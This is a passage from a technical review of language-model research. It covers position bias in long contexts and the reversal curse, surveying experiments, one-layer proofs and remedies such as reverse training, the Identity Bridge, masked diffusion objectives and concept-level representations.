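This training also used a new RoPE setting that slows the rotations, so the full improvement can't be credited to the data. But the model kept improving long after the change, and those later gains are better evidence for the effect of training. Training seems mainly to have strengthened mechanisms that the model already had. Of the 30 attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) that were best at copying information from the text, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens, and the list changed even less after that.

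Changing RoPE can also help without any training. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) addresses the noise from RoPE's fast-rotating pairs at long distances. With typical settings, 53 of 64 pairs give a consistent distance signal at 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32,000.

The method runs the model twice. In the first pass, selected attention heads rank the sentences by relevance to the question. In the second pass, the method shortens the distance that irrelevant text after the first relevant sentence takes up in the fast pairs, which brings the relevant sentences closer to the question. The slow pairs keep the original distances, and the text stays in order.

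On NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares few words with the fact needed to answer it, average accuracy rose by 9.0 to 17.6 points across four models. Qwen2.5-7B improved most, from 28.5% to 46.1%. On ordinary question answering, average scores changed by between −0.4 and +2.6 points. The researchers had chosen the attention heads using other NoLiMa examples, which may have inflated the gains on that test.

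Part of the gain comes from identifying the relevant text, however that text is then handled. When a separate program chose the five most relevant chunks and deleted the rest, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.1% with ordinary RoPE. When the researchers marked the relevant sentences by hand and applied their RoPE method, it scored 47.3%. Even with the right evidence brought closer, the model failed more than half the time, so distance was only part of its difficulty. These averages don't separate facts in the middle of the input from facts near the ends.

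Extra training data has partly remedied models' failures at counting back from the end of a list. *The Position Curse* describes a training set of about 70,000 examples, in which most of the generated questions involve counting backwards or from another item. Training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, improved all four model families tested. Training all the original weights gave less consistent gains, but it used only a fifth as many passes through the data and a lower learning rate.

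The improvement carried over to questions about Python code that the models hadn't trained on. Qwen3.5-4B went from 32.2% to 70.8% overall, and from 17% to 71% on indexing from the end of a list. It reached only 44% when it had to look up one item and use it as the position of another. The Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters improved much less, from 43.8% to 52.6%. These networks could therefore learn something that their original training data had left out, but the new examples didn't teach them a method that works reliably in every form of the task.

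The evidence that training data can fix a position failure is strongest for finding a fact in the middle of a prompt by its content, where suitable training has greatly reduced the deficit. For counting backwards, training has closed only part of the gap. The failure on problems surrounded by other unsolved problems persisted in all four newer models that Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested. They tested only finished models and didn't try training one on such prompts, so their results don't show that this failure is a limit of the architecture.

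## Why facts are recalled in one direction only

Unlike position bias, the reversal curse affects facts a model learned in training. Training on "A is B" makes a model more likely to produce B when the prompt mentions A, but not A when the prompt mentions B. For example, if the training text always puts Valentina Tereshkova's name before the description "the first woman to travel to space", the model may correctly say who Tereshkova was but fail to name the first woman in space.

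Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, state this as a comparison between names. Let n be the name in a training sentence, d the description that follows it and r another name chosen at random. A model has the curse if, after training on "n is d", P(n | d) is no higher than P(r | d). By this definition, the description gives the model no hint of the right name, which is a more complete failure than ranking that name slightly too low.

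Models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 models of four sizes three solved examples, then gave them a statement linking a name and a description in one order and asked for it in the other. Accuracy was 100% in every case but one, where the smallest model scored 96.67%. Because the question comes after the statement, attention can locate the description in the statement and retrieve the name next to it, whichever came first.

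A language model learns to predict what people write, which isn't always what follows logically. A good predictor would still learn to raise the probability of "B is A" after seeing "A is B", because writers often use both orders. For example, an article that introduces Tereshkova as the first woman in space may later refer to "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova".

### The original experiments

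Berglund and colleagues used invented people so that the models could not have read about them before. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*, and Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Thirty facts appeared only with the name first and thirty only with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. Another thirty appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and tested it with new wordings.

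| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The researchers also compared the probabilities that twelve trained models, three of each size, assigned to correct and random names, and found no significant difference in any of them. Neither a larger set of 40,000 documents nor a switch to a Llama model helped.

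Another experiment shows that the effect isn't limited to statements of identity. The models learned instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The training data also included worked examples for 1,000 of the 1,100 questions, and the test used the other 100. Llama models were right more than 80% of the time with the first form and less than 7% with the second, although both contain the same information.

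In a test with real people, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked for a child of each of these parents, GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The second question covered only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied, so the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%.

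This experiment is weaker evidence than the one with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what data GPT-4 was trained on. OpenAI may also have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, which could make it refuse questions that give a parent's name and ask for the celebrity child. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

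### What next-token training leaves out

If each name and title is a single token, a left-to-right model gives the sentence "Hawthorne composed Melodies" the probability

P(Hawthorne) · P(composed | Hawthorne) · P(Melodies | Hawthorne, composed).

Training on the sentence raises these three probabilities, but none of them is the probability of Hawthorne given Melodies, which is needed to answer "Who composed Melodies?" Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on this sentence may add information about the work to the network's representation of the composer. Adding information about the composer to the representation of the work would also make sense, but doing so doesn't lower the loss.

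In principle, the reverse probability follows from the forward ones by Bayes' rule:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B).

To use the rule, a model would have to compare how well every possible A predicts B. With 10,000 candidate composers, that means 10,000 comparisons. When a prompt ends with "*Abyssal Melodies* was composed by", the network instead computes scores for the next token from weights that training has adjusted for other predictions.

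*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. A sequence of D tokens can be predicted in D! orders, so three tokens allow six. The rules of probability require the individual predictions to multiply to the same joint probability in every order. A trained network can break this rule because it may predict well in the order it was trained on and badly in others. The paper calls this the factorization curse. For example, a model could memorise a list of footballers, each with a name followed by a position and nationality, and still invent answers when asked which players fit a given position and nationality.

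One experiment tested recall in both directions using pairs of made-up keys and values, with no token shared between pairs. The training data contained every pair with the key first, along with some example questions in both directions. On new questions, an ordinary left-to-right model always produced the value from the key and never produced the key from the value. On 10,000 fictional biographies, the model was also 100% accurate when giving a birth date from a name and 0% accurate when giving a name from a birth date.

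Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the role of the missing training signal more directly. They used two training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model restore them. Both produced reverse recall of 17% to 100% on three sets of invented facts. When the researchers hid other words but never A, reverse recall fell to 0% on all three sets. To recall A from B, the models had to practise predicting A from B, not just B from A.

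A network that reversed every sentence automatically would make other mistakes. "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a loss that treated both directions alike might teach a model to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall". A model has to learn which relations are reversible and how to express the reverse. Berglund and colleagues added examples in both orders, which should have helped with this, but they made no difference.

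### A proof for one layer

Zhu and colleagues prove that the reversal curse arises in a simplified single-layer transformer. Each training sentence consists of an entity, a relation and a second entity, each a single token. Some pairs of entities appear in both orders and others in only one. The model's prediction of the last token depends on a table of scores, with a row for each entity that can start a sentence and a column for each token that can end one. The scores in the first entity's row determine the probability of each possible last token.

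All scores start at zero. When the network trains on a sentence that starts with A and ends with B, the score of each candidate x in row A changes in proportion to

(1 if x is B, otherwise 0) − P(x | A).

The score for B rises and all the other scores in the row fall. The other rows, including row B, do not change.

The table below shows how this works for two facts, that Barrington directed *Journey* and that Hawthorne composed *Melodies*, both learned with the person first. The vocabulary contains only these four entities to keep the numbers simple. The scores are the network's once each top row has moved far enough for the right answer to reach 3.

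| Start of the sentence | Barrington | Hawthorne | Journey | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Hawthorne | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Journey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Melodies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward scores are in the upper right of the table. Given Hawthorne, the probability of Melodies is e³ / (e³ + 3e⁻¹), or about 95%. The reverse scores, in the lower left, are all the same, so given Melodies, the network assigns 25% to each of the four entities, including Barrington. More training on the same two sentences would push the 95% towards 100% and leave the 25% unchanged.

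For a vocabulary of M tokens, Zhu and colleagues prove that the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability never exceeds 1/M, the level of a random guess. This holds even though the network learns many other pairs in both orders. Learning each of those pairs changes only that pair's two rows of weights, so it doesn't help the network reverse the pairs that appear in one order only.

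Each score in this proof can change independently of the rest. A real network produces such scores by multiplying matrices, so training on one pair could affect the scores of others. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses a one-layer transformer whose table of scores is the product of two trained matrices. Many tables fit the forward facts, and gradient descent tends towards one with the smallest possible nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size. Ma and colleagues prove that in this table the right answer to a reverse question has the same score as every other candidate of its kind.

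The theorem assumes that attention gives the entity and the relation equal weight, that the smallest table is unique, and that the vectors for the two relations (such as "husband" and "wife") are exact opposites. The last assumption should make the task easier, because it builds in the fact that the relations are inverses, yet the network still fails. However, the table has room for the reverse scores, and the same network can learn to rank the right answer first after a small change to its training data. The theorem therefore describes the solution that training reaches. Unlike the proofs about parity with hard attention, it doesn't show that the network is unable to represent the answer.

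Deeper networks could behave differently, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 entity pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The model learned its training sentences almost perfectly, but when tested on the 60 pairs in the order it had not seen, it did no better than a uniform guess. The scores linking those entities in the untrained direction stayed close to zero.

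### How strong the effect is in frontier models

The complete failure in these experiments doesn't carry over to the questions people ask leading models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, a direct question asks for the entity that comes later in the passage, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. For example, if the passage says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

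The researchers first checked whether a model had stored the fact. With the model's thinking turned off, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the later entity appears, and asked it either to continue the passage or to answer a question about what comes next. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts.

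With thinking off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

Direction affected recall less than how well known the fact was. With thinking off, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of encoded facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 63.3% from the least visited fifth.

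The 9-point gap, though small next to the results for invented people, probably understates the curse. Calderon and colleagues defined the direction of a question by the order in a single Wikipedia passage. If another page says that the Boardwalk hosted the first gig by Oasis, the model has also trained on the "reverse" order, so the reverse question is a forward question for it.

Suppose GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of facts in any order it has trained on and none in an order it hasn't. It would then score 74% on reverse questions if its training text contained about 89% of the facts in both orders. That share is plausible for Wikipedia facts, which other websites repeat in many forms. The observed gap is therefore compatible with either a complete failure on facts that appear in only one order or a mild difficulty with all facts. This calculation is only an illustration, because reverse questions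 may also be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to word order.

Kitouni and colleagues found a sign of this effect when they trained Mistral 7B further on Wikipedia passages and then asked it about the facts in both directions. It answered 21% of forward questions and 5.2% of backward ones correctly. Its backward score had been about the same before this training, which suggests that the model had learned those answers earlier, from text that gave the facts in the other order.

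Even very large training sets don't contain every fact in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the curse still appears after training on trillions of tokens, and attributes this to Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most mentions and most items are rare. More text mostly adds mentions of well-known facts. An obscure fact may appear in only one or two sentences that put the same entity first.

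### Whether the reverse fact is missing

Calderon and colleagues also asked their questions in multiple-choice form, with four options. In this format, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers argue that a model that had not learned the reverse association should fail in any format. They conclude that the models have learned it and have trouble only with recalling it.

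This conclusion is too strong, because answer options change what the model has to recall. In an open question about the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, the model has to recall Hawthorne from the title. If Hawthorne is one of the options, it can start from his name, recall what he composed and match that to the question. In the table of scores above, the row for Hawthorne gives Melodies a score of 3 and the row for Barrington gives it −1, so a network could choose correctly even though every reverse score is zero.

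In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found evidence that models answer multiple-choice questions in this way. They trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented people, then asked for the name that matched a description. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. Scores on open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the reply. On multiple-choice questions, guessing among the four options would score 25%.

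| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

After training with the name first, the models could hardly answer until they were given the options. After training with the description first, they could nearly always give the name without options, but did little better than chance when they had to pick it from a list. This second result also counts against the explanation that the models learned only which names and descriptions occurred together, because they would then do equally well after either training order.

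Lin and colleagues suggest that models start from the names in the question. When asked to write a relevant fact before choosing, four of the models began that fact with a name in 70% to 100% of cases. One of them had learned that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Asked to choose the composer from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed the work and chose him. It had never learned to recall a description from a name, so starting from the names led to a wrong answer.

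These models are much smaller than GPT-5, and frontier models may handle answer options differently. But the experiment shows that a model can succeed on multiple-choice questions without a stored link from B to A. The test for encoding doesn't require one either, since the model has to produce the later entity after reading the earlier one. A model can therefore pass both tests on a fact it has learned only in the forward direction.

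Whether the reverse fact is "missing" depends on what counts as the fact. The information is in the weights, because a model that could try out every composer would find the right one. The experiments with invented people fail to find a direct link from the work to the composer. Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked inside models that had learned to answer in both directions, and found the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe couldn't detect whether a step from a fact led to its reverse or to some other fact. This suggests that a network stores the two directions as separate entries, so it can have one without the other, although the probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

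The benefit of thinking fits this account. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps models answer simple factual questions that need no chain of reasoning. Part of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 20.6% with thinking off and 26.2% when they replaced its thinking with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Accuracy fell again when the repeated text was very long.

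The content of the thinking helps as well. Models tend to list possible answers and related facts, which make the right answer easier to recall. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers supplied the list without the tenth king. In general, such lists of facts, with any statement of the answer removed, recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

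Gekhman and colleagues didn't study reverse questions separately, but the same process could turn a reverse question into several forward ones. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a model could list bands from Manchester, where the club was, and recall where each played its first gig. This works only if the model lists Oasis and recalls the other facts correctly. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

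For a well-known band, many other facts can lead a model to the name. Uriah Hawthorne exists only in a few sentences about one symphony, so a model that starts from the symphony has no other facts to lead it to the name. Thinking would probably help it much less than it helps GPT-5 with Wikipedia facts.

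## Which changes remove the reversal curse

Researchers have reduced or removed the reversal curse by changing the training data, the training objective and the way a network represents names. Some of these changes train the network to recall A from B. Others never show it the tested facts in reverse, so it has to infer the reversed versions. Only success without seeing the reversed facts shows that a network has learned how to reverse a fact.

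### Showing facts in both orders

The simplest remedy is to write each fact in both orders. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts about invented people. Family facts always had the order "A is the father of B", while facts about jobs came in both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"). The models did far worse on family facts when the question gave B and asked for A, but their accuracy on jobs was almost the same in both directions. The comparison is imperfect because there were only 300 jobs but up to a million possible names.

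The same experiment tests whether models fail because they don't understand inverse relations. If the training text contains only "A is the father of B", answering "Who is the son of A?" requires knowing how fathers relate to sons, but the question still names A and asks for B, as in the training order. With suitable amounts of training, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly, but they did much worse when the question named B and asked for A. Symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn, showed the same gap. Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that word order causes the failure, rather than a poor understanding of the relation.

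Golovneva and colleagues automated the remedy by training on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. Reversing word by word also reverses names, so Mary Lee Pfeiffer becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". In a test with invented names, the models were trained on every pair in one order and on half the pairs in the other order too, then were tested on reversing the rest. Models trained the ordinary way scored 0%. Those trained with word-by-word reversal scored 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, while those trained on reversed sentences with names kept intact scored 100% at every length.

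Even so, reversed text helps only with the associations it contains. In another test, invented biographies gave a person's name and then six facts about them. After training on reversed text that kept names intact, a model gave the full name from all six facts 99% of the time, but never from the birth date alone. The name came after all the facts in the reversed biographies, so the model had been trained to predict it from the whole set. The gain was also small on real text. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with reversal named a celebrity from their parent within ten attempts 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained normally with the same amount of computation.

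### Adding statements without new facts

Ma and colleagues tried to make a network infer the reverse facts instead. Their method, the Identity Bridge, adds statements that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These statements change which solution gradient descent reaches, even though they contain no information about who is married to whom.

Their one-layer transformer can't reverse facts when it is trained only on forward facts. Under nearly the same assumptions as in their proof of the curse, they prove that if the training data also contains an identity statement for every entity, the right answer to a reverse question scores higher than every other entity. The forward and reverse relations have opposite vectors, and the identity relation gets the zero vector, halfway between them.

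A simplified calculation for one couple shows why this works. Each row of the table is a name in the question, and each column is a possible answer.

| Name in the question | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | c |
| Bob | x | 1 |

The identity statements produce the two 1s, and the fact that Alice's husband is Bob produces c. No training sentence determines x, the score that leads from Bob back to Alice. As long as c and x are between 0 and 1, the square of the table's nuclear norm, which gradient descent tends to keep small, is

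4 + (c − x)²,

which is smallest when x = c. The reverse score therefore rises to match the forward one, although the network never trained on the reverse fact. Without the identity statements, the two 1s can shrink to 0. The square of the norm is then (c + |x|)², which is smallest when x = 0, and the network has the reversal curse. (The calculation leaves out the relations and the other couples, which the full proof includes.)

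Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples. The model answered almost no reverse questions when trained on forward facts alone, but about half of them with their version of the Identity Bridge. With the Bridge, it did about as well on parents and children.

However, the plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work in this model. The training data had to include "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", along with "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The first of these comes much closer to stating the reverse fact, because it trains the model to answer "Alice" when asked for the wife of someone whom another training sentence identifies as Bob. The model still has to connect the two sentences, because the data never includes "The wife of Bob is Alice".

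The new sentence also teaches the model a bad shortcut, repeating the name after "wife of". Early in training, the model nearly always answered that the wife of Bob is Bob, and this error never disappeared completely. Repeating the forward fact six times for each identity statement helped the model make the real inference instead of using the shortcut.

The result also depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Some dependence on weight decay fits the theory, because weight decay also favours a small nuclear norm. Name length mattered even more. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names.

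### Training on hidden words

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the training objective in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. They used GLM, a model that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides, which is called blank infilling. They trained it on Berglund and colleagues' descriptions of invented people, always with the name first, and then asked for the name that matched a description. Versions with 2 and 10 billion parameters both scored 0% after next-token training, but 88% and 74% after blank infilling.

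The network and the facts were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the training method matters. But blank infilling also lets the model use words after the gap, so the attention mask changed along with the objective. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested one method that removes the causal mask and another that keeps it. The first, masked language modelling, hides some words and lets the network use everything around them. The second puts a copy of the sentence with hidden words in front of the intact sentence, and trains on predicting the intact one from left to right:

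[hidden] is B. A is B.

The network reads B before it has to predict A. The causal mask is still in place, so the mask doesn't prevent a network from learning the reverse direction.

The table shows how often each method recalled A from B when the training data stated the facts only in the forward order. Ordinary next-token training scored close to 0% on all three sets.

| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked copy before the sentence | Either method, A never hidden |
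|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented facts of three tokens | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The gap between the first two columns doesn't show that masked language modelling is the better objective. In the last two rows, the first method used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the second used a version of Gemma 3 (four billion). The two models also had different earlier training.

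In these experiments, the network had to be trained to predict a word before it could recall it, as the last column shows, and this was also true in the forward direction. A further test hid A and the relation during training but never B. The network then failed to recall B from A, even though it had always read the fact in that order. It had learned to use B to predict the hidden words, but not to produce B as an answer.

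The masked-copy method can count as a change to the data or to the objective. The network still predicts the next token, but in text rearranged so that B comes before A. In that respect, the method resembles those that write each fact in both orders.

### Why diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models also learn by restoring hidden words. Restoring a hidden A from a visible B changes row B in the table of scores from the one-layer proof of the reversal curse. Answering a reverse question requires that row, and next-token training on "A is B" leaves it unchanged.

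*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. The model is trained on "[hidden] is B", where the gap comes before B. The reverse question is "B is [hidden]", where the gap comes after B, and training on one arrangement doesn't necessarily help with the other.

In a one-layer diffusion model, the amount that B adds to the score for A is

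attention weight from the gap to B × stored strength of the link from B to A.

RoPE and ALiBi affect only the first factor, because they use position to set where the model attends, without changing the information it collects. Training on "[hidden] is B" raises the same stored strength that "B is [hidden]" uses. Jeon and colleagues prove that a small training step on one arrangement, applied to these stored strengths, also reduces the loss on the other.

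The model must also pay enough attention to B when it is asked the reverse question. With ALiBi, the attention scores in the two arrangements differ only by a constant, so they are perfectly correlated. With RoPE, the expected correlation is at least 0.337 at distances of up to 50 tokens, if queries and keys satisfy certain statistical assumptions. The argument fails for older encodings that add a position vector to each embedding, because the information that B supplies depends on B's position.

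The test used one-layer diffusion models trained on sequences that contained a lower-case letter, its upper-case partner and placeholders. The lower-case letter always came first in training, and the models had to recover it from its partner in both orders. Only the positional encoding varied.

| Positional encoding | Trained order, 10 tokens | Reverse order, 10 tokens | Trained order, 20 tokens | Reverse order, 20 tokens |
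|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added position vectors | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

A one-layer next-token model scored above 99% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. With the same objective and data, the choice of positional encoding made the difference between weak and almost perfect transfer. The test is simpler than reversing a real fact, because it only swaps two symbols and doesn't require turning a relation such as "parent" into "child".

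Larger diffusion models show the same advantage. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three models that predict the next token on facts stated in one order only. The facts came from T-REx, which links entities to descriptions, and from a second set that links parents to their children.

| Model | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reverse order | Parent and child, reverse order |
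|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream-7B | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Dream started out as a next-token model, which may be why it did worse than LLaDA on T-REx.

Diffusion training doesn't always help this much. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA on statements such as "A's parent is B" and then on matching questions. The model correctly answered 92% of questions like "Who is A's parent?" but only 46.7% of those like "Who is B's child?" Wording caused part of the drop, since the model scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the first question. Direction clearly mattered for companies and their chief executives. The model scored 77.8% on reworded questions that still named the company, but below 1% on questions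 that named the executive.

The training on questions may explain some of this failure. He and colleagues kept the question visible and hid only the answer for 50 passes through the data, so the model was trained to recall B from A but never A from B. They attribute the failure to one-way data, too few examples of inverse relations, and the hiding of single tokens within a name, which lets the model predict "York" from "New". Their remedy hides whole names and adds 200 pairs in both orders and 200 examples that link a relation to its inverse. It raised the score on "Who is B's child?" by only 3.1 points, to 49.8%, and left the scores for executives below 3%. The training data had 1,513 pairs of parent and child, so the 200 pairs shown in both orders could account for the whole gain if the test included them.

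### Giving each concept its own representation

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that showing a network the reverse direction or having it practise that direction avoids the real problem, because the network still doesn't store a fact and its reverse as one piece of knowledge. They tested whether an ordinary next-token transformer could learn reversal as a rule. They trained it on facts about one group of entities in both directions and facts about a second group in only one, then tested it on the missing directions for the second group.

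At first, every person and every relation had its own single embedding. The transformers learned to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first. Networks with 1 layer and with 18 layers both succeeded, and results generally improved with more entities to learn from.

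The researchers then kept the facts and the rule the same but gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Ordinary transformers now scored 0.0%, regardless of depth.

Wang and Sun suggest two reasons, one of which is inconsistency in how the network represents the same person. When it reads a name, its lower layers combine the tokens into an internal vector for the person. When it has to produce that name as an answer, its upper layers represent the person in a form suited to predicting the next token. Nothing forces these two representations to match, so what the network learns about Mary Stone as a subject may not be available when she is the answer.

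The other is entanglement. Let a and b be the internal vectors of two people, and let α and β be the activations from which a layer computes them. Let g_a and g_b be the directions in which the vectors should move to reduce the loss. After a training step of size η, the vector a changes by

η · (‖α‖² · g_a + (α · β) · g_b).

The second term is unwanted because it moves a in the direction meant for b. It disappears only if the activations don't overlap. Names that share a token tend to produce overlapping activations, so learning something about Tom Smith also changes what the network represents about Tom Stone.

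To fix the inconsistency, the researchers trained a network to predict concepts instead of tokens. One module turns each name into a vector. A second module predicts the answer's vector from the vectors of the subject and the relation. It learns by distinguishing the right vector from those of the other concepts in the same training batch. Because the first module produces the vectors for both subjects and answers, each person has the same representation in both roles.

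This network learned to reverse facts, but it did worse as it got deeper and as more people shared each name token. Some deeper networks scored near zero when 20 people shared a token. Making the layers wider helped a little. Replacing the module that reads names with a memory layer helped much more. A memory layer is a very wide layer with only a few units active at once. It gives each name almost its own entry, so learning about one person hardly affects another. Capacity doesn't explain the gain, because an ordinary module with nearly as many parameters did much worse. Memory layers failed when the network still predicted tokens, so they help only once the representations are consistent.

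The fix depends heavily on what the researchers already knew about the task. They had to mark where each name ended so that the network could use the vector at that point. The memory layer works because every name in the experiment belongs to exactly one concept, and the layer would hinder learning if a person had two names. The network also outputs a vector rather than text, and the researchers compare that vector with those of all known concepts. Wang and Sun acknowledge these limits and regard the general problem as unsolved.

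Single-token names also don't guarantee that the reversal curse disappears. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments, the simplest facts used one token per entity, and the training data included almost all other facts in both directions. Models trained on next-token prediction still scored close to 0% on the missing directions. Wang and Sun used more entities, trained for three million steps and reported the best result reached during training, but neither study tested whether these differences explain why their results disagree.

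An ordinary transformer can also succeed with longer names. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained next-token models on 1,000 invented families and left out every father and mother relation for half of them. To name a child's father in that half, a model had to reverse a fact about the father's son or daughter. Every model failed with a weight decay below 1. At higher values, some models became almost perfect and others still failed, depending on the random seed.

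The names in this experiment make the inference easier. All members of a family share a middle name and a surname, so a question about Tom Scott Wall's father contains most of the answer, Julian Scott Wall. The model was also trained to produce "Julian" after that family name, for example when naming Emily Scott Wall's husband, so it only has to choose the right member of a small family. In Wang and Sun's data, by contrast, the name in the question gives no clue to the name in the answer, which may be why their ordinary transformers failed completely.

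### Whether separate entries solve the problem

Coda-Forno and colleagues note that one could see how a network stores a fact as an implementation detail if the network can answer in both directions. Their successful models had learned more than that A and B go together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model didn't complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

Their evidence that the network stores a fact and its reverse separately is fairly weak. They found that the internal states for the two are far apart, and they found no special link between them using a linear probe. But they measured each state just before the network answers, when one state has to produce B and the other A. The states would differ to some extent even if the network derived both answers from a single stored fact.

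Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, provide stronger evidence by intervening in the network. They hid both entities in a sentence, then restored individual internal states to see which ones brought back the right answer. In LLaDA, the first attention layer adds the wording of the relation to the vector of the visible entity, and roughly the next eight layers use the combined vector to look up the answer. The model therefore looks up the same fact with a different vector depending on which entity the question gives.

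This affects model editing, which changes a stored fact by adjusting a few weights instead of retraining the model. Editing methods designed for next-token models improved accuracy on reverse questions by less than three percentage points. When Guo and colleagues wrote the new fact separately for each direction, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

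The shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe is consistent with this. In their analysis, "[hidden] is B" and "B is [hidden]" share the link from B to A, while the link from A to B is a separate number. Diffusion models learn both links because training sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B, and a suitable positional encoding lets each link work in either word order.

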